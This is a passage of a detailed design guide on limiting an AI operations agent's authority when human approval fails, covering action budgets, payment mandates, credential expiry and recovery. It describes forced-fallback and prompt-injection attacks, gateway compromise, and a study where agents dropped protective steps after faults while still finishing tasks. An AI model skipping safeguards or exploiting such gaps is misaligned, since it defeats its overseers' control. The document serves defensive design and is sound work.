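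Suppose the shop's database accepts 500 connections and each web server opens 40, so the four usual servers use 160. Traffic rises during the outage, and the agent adds servers one at a time. Eight extra servers bring the total to 480 connections. The ninth would bring it to 520, so the database starts refusing connections and the checkout fails. If the checkout stays down from 3:00 to 7:00, the shop loses $8,000, about three times the supposed worst case, even though the agent stayed within every limit and added only nine servers at $48 each.

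A limit of eight extra servers would prevent this and reduce the bound to $2,534. The gateway could instead refuse a new server unless the database has at least 40 connections free, a condition that would adapt better if the database changes. To find such problems beforehand, somebody who knows the system has to check what the permitted actions share, such as a database, a network link or a spending account.

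Podala Narasimha describes another way permitted actions can combine to cause harm. Without any attacker involved, an agent keeps restarting a program that is failing because of a fault in its database. Each restart is allowed, but the restarts make things worse. The design limits changes to any one object and adds a circuit breaker, a rule that stops further attempts when earlier ones haven't helped and hands the problem to a person.

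The shop could block a third restart of any server after two have failed to clear the fault. On a night when restarts don't help, the agent would then stop after eight restarts across the four servers, though the budget allows 20.

### Lists, conditions and a model's judgement

| | Fixed list | Rules with conditions | Limits judged by a model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Example | Restart web-1, web-2, web-3 or web-4 | Restart any web server if at least three others are healthy | Allow restarts that are a sensible response to the fault |
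| Clarity | Anyone can read it and count what it permits | Readers have to work out how the rules interact | Easy to read, but nobody can list what it permits |
| Coverage | Only the cases its writer named | New cases that meet the conditions | Potentially any case |
| Predictability | The same request always gets the same answer | The answer is the same if the measured facts are the same | The answer may change with the wording, the context or a new model |

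A fixed list goes out of date when the shop adds web-5. A rule about "any web server" covers the new machine immediately, but the gateway has to know which machines are web servers. If it relies on a label, anybody who can edit labels can extend the agent's limits to the payment database. A list is better for four servers, but a rule becomes more attractive for 400.

Some limits, such as a ban on messages that reveal confidential plans, are hard to write in either form. *Agent-Native Applications* suggests using fixed checks for permissions and budgets, and models for questions of meaning like this one. It calls a model's decisions probabilistic enforcement, and leaves open how to define such limits well enough to test whether a system complies. OpenAI similarly says that its automated reviewer is "not a deterministic security guarantee". The tests described earlier support that warning,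 since their results varied widely.

A model can still check restarts without weakening the bound if it can only refuse them. The gateway first checks that a restart is within the envelope, then asks the model whether anything looks wrong. A mistaken refusal may prolong an outage, but a mistaken approval can't allow a 21st restart. If the model could add actions of its own choosing, the shop would have no maximum count or loss for the calculation. Restarts that the substitute checker approves earlier in the night should also count towards the 20, since no person reviewed them.

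### Different permissions for different systems

Podala Narasimha's design gives an agent more or less freedom depending on the type of action and the system it affects. That system might be staging, which is a test copy of the live system, or production, which is the live system.

| Type of action | Development | Staging | Production |
|---|---|---|---|
| Read | Automatic | Automatic | Automatic |
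| Propose a change | Automatic | Automatic | Automatic, but a person decides whether to adopt it |
| Make a change | Automatic | Notify a person | Get approval |
| Delete | Get approval | Get approval | Refuse |

This arrangement lets a company widen an agent's permissions gradually, starting where mistakes are cheap.

The table has no column for a night when nobody can approve anything. Read literally, it wouldn't let the agent change production at all, which is a sensible starting point. The shop's envelope makes a narrow exception for three kinds of production change and keeps the ban on deletions.

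The design's sample rules for the gateway don't quite match the table. The table lets the agent restart programs in development automatically, but the gateway would refuse because none of the sample rules covers this and the default is to refuse. A developer would notice and add the missing rule. If the default were to allow, a missing rule could give the agent an extra power in production, and quite possibly nobody would notice until the agent used it.

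Podala Narasimha reports no measurements of how well the design works and acknowledges that rules can't test whether a permitted action is wise. For example, restarting a healthy server at a bad time would pass every check.

### Signing for purchases in advance

Online shoppers have the same problem, but can plan for it, when they want an agent to buy something while they are away. The Agent Payments Protocol (AP2), which also ties approvals to exact actions, lets them sign limits beforehand. *Agent Payments Protocol Documentation* gives the example of a buyer who wants two concert tickets as soon as they become available, for no more than $1,000.

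In AP2's current specification, *Agentic Payment Protocol (v0.2)*, the agent first drafts two "open mandates", one covering what it may buy and the other how it may pay. A trusted screen that no language model controls shows both to the buyer and signs them after the buyer agrees. The mandates contain the agent's public key, so another agent can't use them.

The buyer can then leave. When the tickets go on sale, the agent fills a basket and the seller signs the contents and price. The agent signs two "closed mandates", which tie the buyer's permission to that exact basket. The company that holds the buyer's payment details checks the payment against the buyer's limits, and the seller checks the basket. Ordinary code has to do these checks, even if either company also uses AI agents.

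AP2's *Payment Mandate* covers many parts of an envelope. A buyer can limit the amount of each payment, the total, the number and frequency of payments, the sellers, the payment cards and the dates. For example, a buyer could allow monthly payments of up to $100.50, at most 12 times, with a total budget of $1,000. Nine full payments come to $904.50, and a tenth would exceed the budget. Whoever checks the payments has to keep a running total, because the tenth payment contains no record of the previous nine.

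AP2's *Checkout Mandate* limits what goes into the basket. If the buyer asks for one pair of shoes, in red or blue, and one pair of socks, the agent may buy the red shoes with the socks. It may not buy both pairs of shoes, or the shoes alone. It also may not split the order between two baskets, since that would make duplicates harder to prevent.

The specification is also unclear about the units of its numerical limits. It defines the maximum for each payment as a whole number of cents, but one of its examples gives the maximum as 100.50. It doesn't specify a unit for the budget. A budget of 1000.00 probably means $1,000, but a program that counts in cents would read it as $10. Anyone writing an envelope should put the unit next to every number.

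The shop could sign a mandate each evening for its storage extensions. The mandate would name the cloud company as the only seller and allow three payments of up to $50 each, with a total of $150, until 7:00. The payment company could then refuse a fourth purchase even if the shop's own gateway let it through.

Under AP2, the agent must not reuse an open mandate unless it has a receipt showing that the earlier attempt failed, but AP2 relies on the agent's side to enforce this important protection. An agent under an attacker's control could ignore this rule, so AP2's *Implementation Considerations* suggests having ordinary code check each closed mandate before the agent's key signs it. The specification doesn't yet cover an agent that passes its mandate to another agent.

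### How limits widen, and why they should expire

Claude Code users can write rules that let the agent run chosen shell commands without asking for approval. Anthropic reports that by June 2026, 49.5% of active users of the command-line version had written at least one such rule, and that the share was growing by roughly one percentage point a week.

Many of these rules hardly limited the agent. Anthropic reports that 5% of them allowed any shell command, and another 43% allowed any program in a language such as Python. A Python program can delete files or send them to a stranger, so permission to run Python is close to permission to do anything.

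Anthropic doesn't make clear whether the 5% and 43% are shares of all these users or only of those who had written a rule. If they are shares of all users, almost everyone who wrote a rule wrote a nearly unlimited one. If they are shares of rule-writers, just under half of them did, or about 24% of all users, which is still high. Also, 62% of users had at some point switched off permission checks or clicked "don't ask again" for shell commands, and a quarter of interactive sessions began with the checks off.

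Anthropic published these figures to promote its automated checker, and they describe developers using a coding tool, not teams preparing for an outage. Both groups probably face the same pressure to write broad rules, because narrow rules cause a small annoyance every day, while broad ones cause no trouble until something goes badly wrong.

OpenAI advises its users to permit a precise command such as "cargo test", which runs a project's tests, instead of every command that begins with "python". Even then, an agent that can edit the tests can make them do something else. AWS advises companies to tie each standing permission to a specific command, form of input or resource. It also tells them never to approve all future operations of a given type, because that removes people from the decision entirely.

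Narrow limits also go out of date. The machine called web-4 in March might hold the payment database by September. If the shop grows until three minutes of downtime costs $300, the same 20 restarts could cost $6,000, and the bound rises from $2,630 to $6,630 even though no rule has changed.

Each limit should therefore expire on a set date unless somebody signs it again. AWS recommends regularly reconfirming riskier standing permissions, or not granting them at all. AP2 recommends the shortest expiry that still lets the agent finish its task, and its sample mandates last one hour. The shop's envelope has to cover an outage on any night, so three months is more realistic. It should expire on a weekday morning, after a week's warning, because a limit that lapses at midnight could leave the agent unable to do anything useful at 2:00.

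At each review, the owners can check how often the agent used each permission and how often the gateway refused a request. They should remove a permission that the agent hasn't needed in a year, unless it covers a rare emergency they still expect. Repeated refusals may justify widening a limit, but only after somebody recalculates the bound.

### Emergencies that nobody foresaw

The owners can't foresee every emergency, however carefully they write the envelope. For example, the checkout's security certificate might expire at 3:00, and customers' browsers would then stop connecting. The agent could renew the certificate in a minute, but the envelope doesn't include renewing certificates. If the shop couldn't reach an engineer before 7:00, it would lose $8,000.

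Adding a last line that lets the agent do whatever an emergency requires would remove the worst-case bound, and an attacker could fake the emergency.

Unforeseen cases should instead trigger the stop behaviour the owners have chosen. In the certificate case, the gateway refuses the renewal, keeps paging the engineers and lets the agent continue with work in the envelope. This works even if the owners didn't predict the certificate fault, because they only need to decide how each of the agent's tasks can stop safely, which is a much shorter list than everything that could go wrong.

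AP2 handles unfamiliar cases similarly. Under AP2's *Agent Authorization*, a program that finds a limit it doesn't recognise must treat the limit as violated. According to AP2's *Flow Examples*, the seller or the payment company can then return an error and bring the buyer back to approve the purchase directly. If the buyer can't be reached, the concert may sell out, but the agent won't have spent money under a limit the program didn't recognise.

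If an unforeseen fault costs the shop $8,000 once every two years, this policy costs it an average of $4,000 a year. Paying for a second on-call engineer may be a cheaper way to reduce that loss than giving the agent wider powers, since an engineer can also handle the next unforeseen fault.

The argument is weaker for systems that can't stop safely. If an agent controls the cooling in a chemical plant, switching the cooling off could be the most dangerous choice available. The agent has to stop by switching to a setting that engineers have already tested, such as full cooling with production shut down. If no such setting exists, the agent shouldn't run the cooling unless somebody on site can take over by hand.

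## Keeping the limits intact under attack

The shop's envelope lets the agent restart web servers without asking, but only while the approval channel is down, so an attacker can gain by disrupting the channel. Disrupting approval to put an agent into its fallback mode is called forced fallback. Suppose an attacker controls the agent through planted instructions. Normally, the engineer sees every restart the agent requests and can refuse it. If the attacker also blocks the engineer's answers, the gateway will permit up to 20 restarts that nobody reviews.

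The weakness exists whenever losing approval lets an agent do things it would otherwise have to request. The shop could remove it by allowing the same restarts, from the same budget, whether or not the engineer is available, so that a disruption gives the agent no extra authority. But an attacker who controls the agent could then use those restarts without disrupting anything, so this approach suits only actions that the owners are content to leave unreviewed every night.

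### Falling back without need

Encrypted connections have had the same problem. Older versions of TLS, the protocol that protects most web traffic, are weaker than newer ones. When a connection failed, some programs retried with an older version in case the server was out of date. Moeller and Langley (2015), in *TLS Fallback Signaling Cipher Suite Value (SCSV) for Preventing Protocol Downgrade Attacks*, warned that attackers could exploit these retries to weaken a connection, and that a network glitch could weaken it by accident. Under their remedy, the program marks the retry as a fallback, and a server that supports a newer version refuses it.

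That standard is now obsolete, but the shop's gateway can apply the same principle. It should open the envelope only after its test of the approval channel and its call to the deputy have both failed. An attacker then has to disrupt both routes.

Agents can also improvise a fallback when nobody has written one for them. In *The Detour Is the Danger*, Ma, Li and colleagues (2026) gave seven language models tasks that required a protective step, such as backing up a file before changing it. Agents dropped the protection after a failure in 41 of 249 runs (16.5%) when the researchers aimed faults at the service behind that step, compared with 9 of 247 (3.6%) when faults were random. Part of the gap arose because the two kinds of run differed in how often they met a fault. In 39 of the 50 runs where agents dropped the protection, they still finished the task, so a user who checked only the result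 would have noticed nothing.

The agents also skipped protections in 84 of 251 runs with no fault, and several of the models are old. Still, the results suggest that the shop can't prevent forced fallback just by leaving the envelope empty. Something outside the agent has to refuse the unprotected action. Ma and colleagues saw no loss of protection in 576 scheduled runs with such a gate, against 97 losses in the 288 runs without one. They acknowledge that a correctly built gate should produce that result, so it doesn't show that a real company's gate covers every route.

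Refusing actions also left work unfinished. When the protective service failed, GPT-4o mini completed 9 of 35 tasks if the gate only blocked actions, and 21 of 33 if the gate also explained which requirement was missing and how to meet it. The shop's gateway should likewise tell the agent what the envelope still permits.

### What the $2,630 covers

Actions in the envelope can't lose more than $2,630, even if an attacker chooses them all, but this bound doesn't cover losses from inaction. If the checkout fails at 2:00 in a way that no action in the envelope can fix, and an attacker blocks approval until 7:00, the shop loses $10,000 in sales while the agent waits. The bound also excludes actions at other companies that don't pass through the gateway, and actions that run under forged approvals, because the gateway counts those as reviewed.

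Information is even harder to limit. The gateway can count restarts, but an agent may combine several permitted reads to learn something its owners never meant it to know. Surapani and colleagues list limiting this kind of accumulation among the main unsolved problems in authorising agents.

### One budget for all outages

The envelope's totals cover a single night, so the owners also have to decide what happens at the next outage. If the gateway starts a new budget for each outage, an attacker who causes five, each lasting most of a night, can cost the shop 5 × $2,630 = $13,150. Five short outages in one night would allow fewer restarts than five long ones, because the limit of three an hour still applies, but the agent could add 50 servers that night instead of ten.

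If one budget persists across outages, the total stays at $2,630 however many there are. The gateway keeps a single count for the signed envelope, and only an engineer's signature can refill the budget, preferably after reading the log. But if the agent uses all its restarts during a genuine outage on Monday and nobody signs before Tuesday night, it can't restart anything on Tuesday.

An automatic refill avoids that problem but gives a patient attacker more to spend. *Towards Elastic Least Privilege for Agent Planning* (2026) proposes a budget that refills steadily up to a maximum. With a maximum of $2,630 and a refill of $10 an hour, an agent could spend up to $9,830 in 30 days.

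In the same design, every earlier request, even a refused one, increases the amount the next one takes from the budget. This increase fades over time. If each request initially adds 100% and that addition halves every ten minutes, requests made 10, 20 and 30 minutes ago multiply the amount by 1 + 0.5 + 0.25 + 0.125 = 1.875. A burst of requests therefore drains the budget quickly, whether an attacker or a recurring fault causes it. If the budget can't cover a request that is otherwise within the rules, the design refers it to the owner. If the owner is unreachable, as may happen during an outage, the gateway would have to refuse the request.

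### When to allow nothing

Where interference is likely, the best envelope may contain no ordinary actions, so that an attacker gains no new authority by disrupting approval. *AuthGuard-R* (2026), a design for robots controlled by language models, rejects ordinary actions if a signature is invalid, the mission has expired or the checking program fails. It authorises only a few emergency actions in advance, such as stopping, returning to a marked safe position and asking for help. The shop's equivalent would be to let the agent finish its current batch, stop and page an engineer.

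It would still give the attacker a stopped agent, which is enough for someone who only wants to hurt the shop's sales. The choice therefore depends on how many outages are attacks and how useful the envelope is in the others. Suppose the envelope saves $1,500 in an ordinary outage, but in an attack it saves nothing and the shop loses the full bound, *B*. The envelope is then worth having if attacks cause less than this share of outages:

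1,500 / (1,500 + *B*)

For a bound of $2,630, the share is 36%. If the envelope also allowed one deletion of the old logs, the bound would rise to $502,630 and the share would fall to 0.3%, or about one outage in 336. Past outages are a poor guide to the real share because a generous envelope gives attackers a reason to cause more outages.

On these figures, an online shop can easily justify a small envelope, but a company whose agent moves large sums should probably allow none. The shop can close its envelope partway through an outage if the gateway detects signs of an attack, such as an approval that matches no request.

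### Limits the agent can't change

Telling an agent its limits doesn't enforce them. *Prompts Don't Protect* (2026) tested three models and found that up to 37% of adversarial attempts succeeded even with the strongest prompt, which listed the permitted tools and prohibited all others. A checking program outside the model cut unauthorised tool calls to zero.

Surapani and colleagues describe a trade-off in where to put such a check. A check close to the model can take more account of the task, but one close to the server or database is harder to avoid. The shop can put checks in both places. Podala Narasimha puts some rules in the Kubernetes server that receives changes to the cluster, where they apply even if the agent uses a stolen credential to bypass the gateway. The shop's cloud company could similarly refuse any deletion that the agent or the gateway requests.

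The owners should sign the envelope so that the gateway can detect changes to it, and they should keep the signing key away from both the agent and the gateway. But a signature doesn't show that an envelope is current. If the owners cut the limit from 20 restarts to 10, the old envelope still has a valid signature. Each version therefore needs a number, and the gateway should refuse any version older than the newest it has accepted.

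Version numbers also help catch queued actions whose authorisation is out of date. *Assurance-Conditioned Continuous Authorization for Autonomous AI Agents* (Shajari, 2026) gives the example of a trading agent that gets permission for an order under version 41 of its authority. Before the order goes out, the agent's trading limit tightens and the version becomes 42, so the program that submits orders rejects the queued order, which then needs fresh authorisation. Shajari tested the approach only in trading, with a simulated broker.

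No credential should allow more than the envelope does, because anyone who obtained a broader one could ignore the envelope. *AgentCap* (Suresh and Gao, 2026) describes a system that issues a signed token for a particular agent, action, resource and purpose. In its sample rules for a bank, a token for sending money lasts 30 seconds and works once. If the shop used similar tokens, one for restarting web-2 couldn't be used to delete a backup.

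The gateway has to keep its count of restarts where the agent can't change it, and the count has to survive a restart of the gateway. *Agenra* (Shivakumar, Priya and Gao, 2026) deducts each action from the budget before it runs and doesn't restore the deduction if the action fails. *Agent libOS* (2026) reserves the most an action could use and releases it if the action certainly never started. If the outcome is unclear and there is no better measurement, it deducts the full amount. These rules use up some of the budget on actions that really did fail. But if failed actions were restored to the budget, an agent limited to 20 restarts could make 30 if ten that seemed to fail had actually happened.

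The 7:00 end time depends on the gateway's clock. If the clock goes back two hours, the envelope lasts until 9:00. The gateway should take the time from several sources the agent can't alter, and separately count the minutes since the fallback began. If these disagree by more than a minute or so, it should treat the envelope as expired, although this means a broken clock could stop useful repairs. The cap of 20 restarts doesn't depend on the time, so it limits the damage even if nobody notices the clock is wrong.

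The shop's envelope forbids sub-agents, but a company that needs them has to apply its limits to them too. In AgentCap, a sub-agent's token must be for the same action and resource as its parent's. Its budget can't be larger, its expiry can't be later, and it must allow fewer levels of further delegation. To keep several sub-agents from each claiming the full budget, *Concordat* (2026) subtracts a sub-agent's allowance from its parent's, while *Agent libOS* counts every action against the budgets of the agent that took it and all the agents above it.

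Even simple budget arithmetic can go wrong. An early version of *Concordat* accepted negative amounts, which could increase a parent agent's allowance when it delegated work, but its developers have fixed this. *Token Budgets* (2026) catalogues 63 incidents in which agents overran their budgets, and uses a programming language that rejects code that tries to spend the same budget twice.

### When withdrawal can't get through

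At 2:20 the shop's owner might learn that an attacker controls the agent and try to withdraw its credentials. The withdrawal message may have to cross the network that the attacker has disrupted, but a credential expires without any message, because the service that checks it only needs the current time.

Parakhin calculates the exposure before a credential expires by multiplying the agent's rate of action by the credential's lifetime. The table shows this exposure for an agent that makes 20 calls a second, and adds a credential that also stops working after 100 calls.

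| Credential lifetime | Most calls before it expires | Most calls with a limit of 100 |
|---|---|---|
| 10 minutes | 20 × 600 = 12,000 | 100 |
| 12 hours | 20 × 43,200 = 864,000 | 100 |

If the owner tries to withdraw the credential at a random point in its life, the average exposure without the extra limit is half as large. Unlike a limit on speed, a limit on calls caps the total number of calls per credential, so a faster agent only reaches the cap sooner. In Parakhin's scheme, an agent that has used up its calls must ask for a new credential, and the issuer refuses if the owner has withdrawn permission.

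A short expiry limits an agent's access only if renewal stops. Suppose the gateway issues ten-minute credentials for an outside company's service and renews them automatically. If the owner can reach the gateway to stop the renewals, the agent's access ends within ten minutes, even if the outside company is unreachable. Otherwise, renewals continue until the envelope ends at 7:00, another four hours and 40 minutes. The owner therefore needs a separate route to the gateway.

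A service can also treat a permission as withdrawn when it can't check its status. In *Sovereign Assurance Boundary* (2026), the component that carries out actions rejects high-consequence ones if it can't get current information about withdrawn permissions, and stored copies of that information expire. This protects against the use of outdated permissions, but a network failure can then stop legitimate work.

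Revoking an agent's credential may not stop everything the agent used it to start. *Authorization Revocation for Long-Running AI Agents* (2026) points out that the agent may already have used the credential to create another one or authorise a later job. If the agent schedules extra servers at 2:05 and loses its credential at 2:15, the servers may still start at 4:00 unless the scheduler rechecks the permission.

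### Permissions that a program can check

Writing an envelope by hand is practical for a few kinds of action on four servers. Researchers are trying to do something similar for agents whose tasks change from hour to hour.

In *Progent* (Shi, He and colleagues, 2025), a language model writes rules for each task that specify which tools the agent may use and with what arguments. The model also proposes changes to the rules as the agent learns more. A separate program then uses formal logic, instead of a language model, to check whether the new rules would allow anything the old ones refused. Changes that allow nothing new take effect immediately, and the rest need approval.

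For the shop, Progent could drop web-4 from the list of servers automatically, but adding web-5 would need an engineer's approval. In tests, only 6% of changes needed approval. Progent can also refuse every expansion, which is the natural setting for an outage. Of the fully automatic settings, this one had the lowest attack success rate.

Limits on the number of uses make such changes harder to judge. In an example adapted from Shivakumar and colleagues, the agent may restart web-2 once and web-1 once, and the gateway searches the permissions in that order. An engineer then widens the permission for web-2 to cover either server. If the agent restarts web-1 first, that uses up the widened permission, and the gateway blocks a later restart of web-2, even though the original permissions allowed both. The agent can also now restart web-1 twice, which the original limits prohibited.

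Shivakumar and colleagues built a check for whether a change to the rules preserves every sequence of actions the old rules allowed. Of 51 sample changes, it accepted exactly the 21 that did. But a change that preserves every old sequence can still be unsafe. For example, raising a limit from one email to two preserves them all but also allows a second email.

AgentCap adds a check on where an argument came from. It rejects a payment if the recipient appears only in a document the agent has read, but the payment can go ahead if the user also named that recipient. The people who write the rules have to decide which sources to trust and which arguments to check.

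### Separating instructions from data

CaMeL, a system from 2025, tries to keep planted text from changing the agent's plan. As *CaMeLoT* (2026) explains, one language model receives only the user's request and writes the plan as a short program. A second model reads untrusted material, such as emails, but can't give the first one instructions. Ordinary software runs the plan, records where each value came from and who may read it, and checks these records before each tool call.

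*Can CaMeLs Talk?* (Peters-Gill, Semler et al., 2026) found that this protection can fail when agents work together, even if each one uses CaMeL. Text that one agent handles as untrusted data can reach the next agent as part of its instructions. The paper's version, multi-CaMeL, sends instructions and data between agents separately.

The table shows how often attacks succeeded in benchmark tests of these systems. The baselines differ because the tests used different models and tasks.

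| System and model | Benchmark | Without the system | With it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Progent, GPT-4o | AgentDojo | 39.9% | 1.0% |
| Progent, GPT-4o | ASB | 70.3% | 3.9% |
| AgentCap, GPT-4o | AgentDojo | 45.6% | 5.1% |
| AgentCap, GPT-5.4 | AgentDojo | 33.2% | 0% |
| AgentCap, GPT-4o | InjecAgent | 23.2% | 8.6% |
| AgentCap, GPT-5.4 | InjecAgent | 12.0% | 0% |
| CaMeL in each agent, five models | MultiAgentDojo | 12.9% | 0.2% |
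| Multi-CaMeL, five models | MultiAgentDojo | 12.9% | 0% |

These reductions are large, but the zeros are uncertain. AgentCap's zero on AgentDojo comes from one run of 949 attacks. If those were a random sample of attacks, the true success rate could still be about 0.3%. Real attackers can also adapt to a defence, though Shi and colleagues tried three kinds of adaptive attack on Progent and found only slight increases in success.

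The protection also reduces how much useful work agents complete. With AgentCap, the share of harmless tasks they completed fell by 3 to 12 percentage points, depending on the model and benchmark. Suresh and Gao report that GPT-4o completed 78% of harmless AgentDojo tasks with AgentCap and 68% with Progent. They wrote AgentCap's rules by hand for each type of work, while a model wrote Progent's during the task, so the comparison partly measures the value of careful human preparation. Multi-CaMeL also reduced how much work agents finished, though only modestly for the strongest models.

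Neither Progent nor AgentCap stops attacks that change only what an agent writes, so an attacker could still make the shop's agent leave a misleading report for the morning. *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too* (2026) points out that CaMeL's approach can't handle a task whose steps appear only in untrusted material, and that an attacker may still influence the data used within a valid plan. For example, if the shop's agent plans to restart a server when its log shows a memory fault, a false log entry could trigger the restart. The envelope's limit on restarts is therefore still necessary.

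### If the gateway is compromised

These results depend on an intact enforcement point. Suresh and Gao assume that nobody has compromised AgentCap's gateway, rule checker or signing keys. *Prompts Don't Protect* likewise excludes attacks that involve a stolen signing key or a compromised list of tools. Shivakumar and colleagues mathematically proved properties of their checker's core, but they must still trust the software that connects it to the agent's tools.

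An attacker who controls the shop's gateway can ignore the envelope, reset the counts and falsify the gateway's log. The gateway also holds the server passwords, so the attacker can do whatever those passwords allow. The attacker can't forge the owners' signature on a new envelope, because the gateway has only the public key, but they can make the gateway skip the signature check.

Only limits that somebody else enforces still hold, such as a ban on deletions at the cloud company or a cap on storage purchases at the payment company. The cloud company's own log would also still be accurate.

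The owners can calculate a separate bound for this case. Suppose the cloud company lets the gateway's account run at most 200 extra servers, at $4 an hour each. Over 12 hours, they would cost $9,600. If the attacker also keeps the checkout down for eight hours, the shop loses another $16,000. The total of $25,600 is almost ten times the envelope's bound, and excludes harm from any customer data the attacker copies.

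Moving authority from the agent to the gateway makes the gateway a more valuable target. It should run as little other software as possible, and its passwords should allow only what the shop needs it to do. The owners also need an account at the cloud company that the gateway can't use, so they can lock the gateway out.

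## Restoring approval and testing the plan

By 7:00 the shop's engineer is back and the phone works. It still isn't safe to switch approval back on, because the gateway may hold requests from 2:00, the agent has acted for hours without review, and nobody yet knows whether the outage was an accident. The shop should return to normal in this order:

| Step | Why it comes at this point |
|---|---|
| 1. Check the channel by another route | Every later step relies on the engineer's answers |
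| 2. Replace keys and passwords if somebody may have forged approvals | An intruder could otherwise approve parts of the recovery |
| 3. Cancel waiting requests and unused approvals | They could run while people are still working out what happened |
| 4. Establish which actions ran | Nobody can safely undo or repeat an action without knowing whether it happened |
| 5. Undo or accept each action | New work could otherwise build on changes the shop is about to reverse |
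| 6. Resume in stages | A fault that the checks missed then does less damage |

To check the channel, a second engineer can call the first on a number the shop wrote down beforehand. The gateway sends two harmless test requests. The first engineer reads out the code on each, approves one and refuses the other, because testing only an approval would miss a fault that turns every answer into a "yes". The second engineer confirms that the gateway recorded both answers correctly.

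One good test doesn't show that the connection will last. If the gateway ended the fallback whenever the phone reconnected, an unstable connection could change the agent's rules several times an hour. The shop could wait for 15 minutes of successful tests before ending the fallback.

If forgery is possible, the shop should save evidence before it changes anything. AWS's *AGENTSEC07-BP04 Behavioral anomaly detection and agent containment* recommends capturing an agent's state for investigators, then isolating the agent by withdrawing its credentials, within minutes. The shop also has to remove any phone the engineer doesn't recognise from the approved devices, or the intruder's key will keep working alongside the new one. New keys take a day to activate, so the engineer uses the spare key from the locked cupboard.

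Cancelling old requests also saves time. If the gateway kept every request from a five-hour outage, 150 would be waiting. The engineer can shrink a backlog by only ten an hour, so clearing them would take 15 hours. Many would be pointless by then, such as a restart of a server that has since recovered. It is better to cancel all 150 and let the agent ask again for what it still needs.

### Sorting the unfinished work

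*HearthNet* (Zhan, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes a prototype in which four AI agents run a smart home. A root agent divides the user's request between two manager agents, one for devices such as lights and speakers and one for phone apps. The fourth agent only keeps a record of what happens.

A manager needs a lease from the root agent before it can change anything. The lease is a short-lived permission that names the manager, the device, the permitted operation and the version of the record the root agent based its decision on. The software controlling each device rejects a command if its lease is missing, has expired, does not cover the command or is tied to an old version of the record.

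When a manager fails partway through a job, the root agent uses the record to sort its tasks into confirmed, in-flight and blocked. It closes the confirmed tasks. It reissues an in-flight task only if another working manager can do it and the current rules allow a new lease. Otherwise, the task waits for a later attempt or goes to a person. Zhan and colleagues don't give a separate rule for blocked tasks.

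In the demonstration, a manager restarts after a crash and resends an old command with its old lease. The root agent rejects the command because the record has since changed. The manager must then load the current state and ask for a new lease. In the tests, the prototype rejected all five stale commands and all five expired or invalid leases, with no false rejections.

HearthNet is a good model for recovering from a plain outage but is less helpful with forgery. Its approver is an AI agent, and Zhan and colleagues assume that agents may crash but don't deceive, leaving compromised agents and replayed messages out of scope.

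The shop can sort its own night's work the same way by comparing the gateway's log with the cloud company's.

| Action | Gateway's log | Cloud company's log | What the engineer does |
|---|---|---|---|
| Restart web-2 | Sent and confirmed | Restarted at 2:20 | Accepts it |
| Extend a log disk | Sent, no reply | Extended at 2:40 | Accepts it and doesn't send it again |
| Add a server | Sent, no reply | Nothing | Cancels it, because traffic has fallen |
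| Delete old logs | Refused | Nothing | Lets the agent ask again |
| Delete a backup | Nothing | Deleted at 3:20 | Treats it as a possible intrusion |

The second and third actions were both in flight, and the shop can't tell from the gateway's log which of them happened. The last action doesn't fit any of HearthNet's three categories because nobody recorded a request for it. The shop would never find it by checking the gateway's log alone.

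### When a lost reply makes an action run twice

When the gateway ordered the disk extension at 2:40, the cloud company added the storage, but its reply got lost. The gateway can't distinguish this from an order that never arrived. If it doesn't resend the order, the shop may go without the extra storage, and if it does, the shop may pay for two extensions.

The gateway solves this by attaching a unique request number to the order, which the cloud company saves with the result. If the same number arrives again, the company returns the saved result without adding more storage. AWS's *REL04-BP04 Make mutating operations idempotent* describes this method. An operation is idempotent if repeating the request has the same effect as making it once.

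Every retry of an order has to carry the same number, even if the gateway restarts between attempts and loses its record of what it sent. AWS's *AGENTREL06-BP04 Implement idempotent task execution patterns* therefore recommends calculating the number from the details of the operation. The shop may want two identical extensions in one night, so those details should include something that distinguishes the orders, such as the one-time number from the approval record or, for an unapproved action, its place in the night's count.

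The gateway's own check of one-time numbers doesn't replace this, because the cloud company also has to recognise a repeated order.

A saved result can be out of date. If someone removed the storage at 3:30, a retry at 7:00 would still return "storage added", so the engineer should check the disk itself. The company may also delete old numbers. If it keeps them for only an hour, it will treat a retry at 7:00 as a new order.

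For services that don't accept request numbers, the gateway can check whether the first request took effect before resending it, though that request may still be on its way. The gateway can also ask for an end state instead of a change. For example, setting a 150-gigabyte disk to 200 gigabytes twice leaves it at 200, while adding 50 gigabytes twice makes it 250. Neither method works for an email to a customer, so a person should decide whether to send it again.

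### Undoing work and starting again

Undoing an action is another consequential action, so it needs approval too. The engineer should usually undo linked actions in reverse order. If the agent added storage and then moved logs onto it, removing the storage first would destroy the logs.

An agent can resume a long task from the last stage it finished. AWS's *AGENTREL07-BP01 Design workflows in stages with incremental recovery* recommends saving each stage's output and checking it before moving on. Suppose the agent stopped after copying batch 23 of the customer records. Customers kept changing their details in the old database for five hours, so some of those 230,000 copies are now out of date. The agent should correct them before it starts batch 24.

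The agent's permissions can return in stages as well. It might read logs and propose actions from 7:30, then restart servers with approval from 8:00. Deletions and payment changes could wait until the engineer has explained every line in both logs. A company with 20 agents should restart one agent first, since all 20 asking for approval at once could overload the engineer again.

### How far back to look

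After a plain outage, the engineer usually needs to check only the actions that ran without approval or were in flight. Suspected spoofing requires a longer review because it may have begun long before anyone noticed it. The review should go back to the last time the shop can show that the channel was sound. Suppose an intruder registered a second phone on Monday afternoon, and the alarm came at 3:00 on Thursday. With eight-hour nights starting at 23:00 and 30 requests an hour, 600 approvals are in doubt. Reviewing them at 90 seconds each would take 15 hours.

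The shop can shorten the work by starting with approvals that the engineer's phone has no record of signing. Among those, changes to accounts and permissions come first because they could let the intruder back in. Payments and deletions come next, while the bank may still be able to stop a transfer. Any backup made since Monday may also contain the intruder's changes.

An apparent outage may be an attack, so a short check is worthwhile even when nobody suspects forgery. The engineer can confirm the approvals, about five of them, from the ten minutes before contact failed. If the engineer denies giving one of them, the shop should begin the longer review.

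### Rehearsing the failure

Companies that use agents should already have emergency instructions for staff, according to AWS's *AGENTOPS07-BP04 Implement break-glass operational runbooks*. The instructions should cover when to start following them, what to do by hand, whom to call and when to return to automation. AWS warns against storing them on a system that would fail along with the agent, or relying on steps that only one or two people know. AWS also recommends that staff talk through the steps every three months and carry them out in a test system twice a year.

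These instructions are for an agent that has failed. AWS's sample triggers include an error rate above 50% for 15 minutes and an outage of all the agent's infrastructure for five minutes. An agent that is only waiting for approval would meet neither condition, so the shop needs its own triggers and drills.

| Drill | What the testers do | What should happen |
|---|---|---|
| Cut the channel | Block traffic between the gateway and the engineer's phone | The gateway declares a disruption and the agent stays inside its envelope |
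| Slow it down | Deliver each answer 12 minutes late | The gateway refuses the expired approvals |
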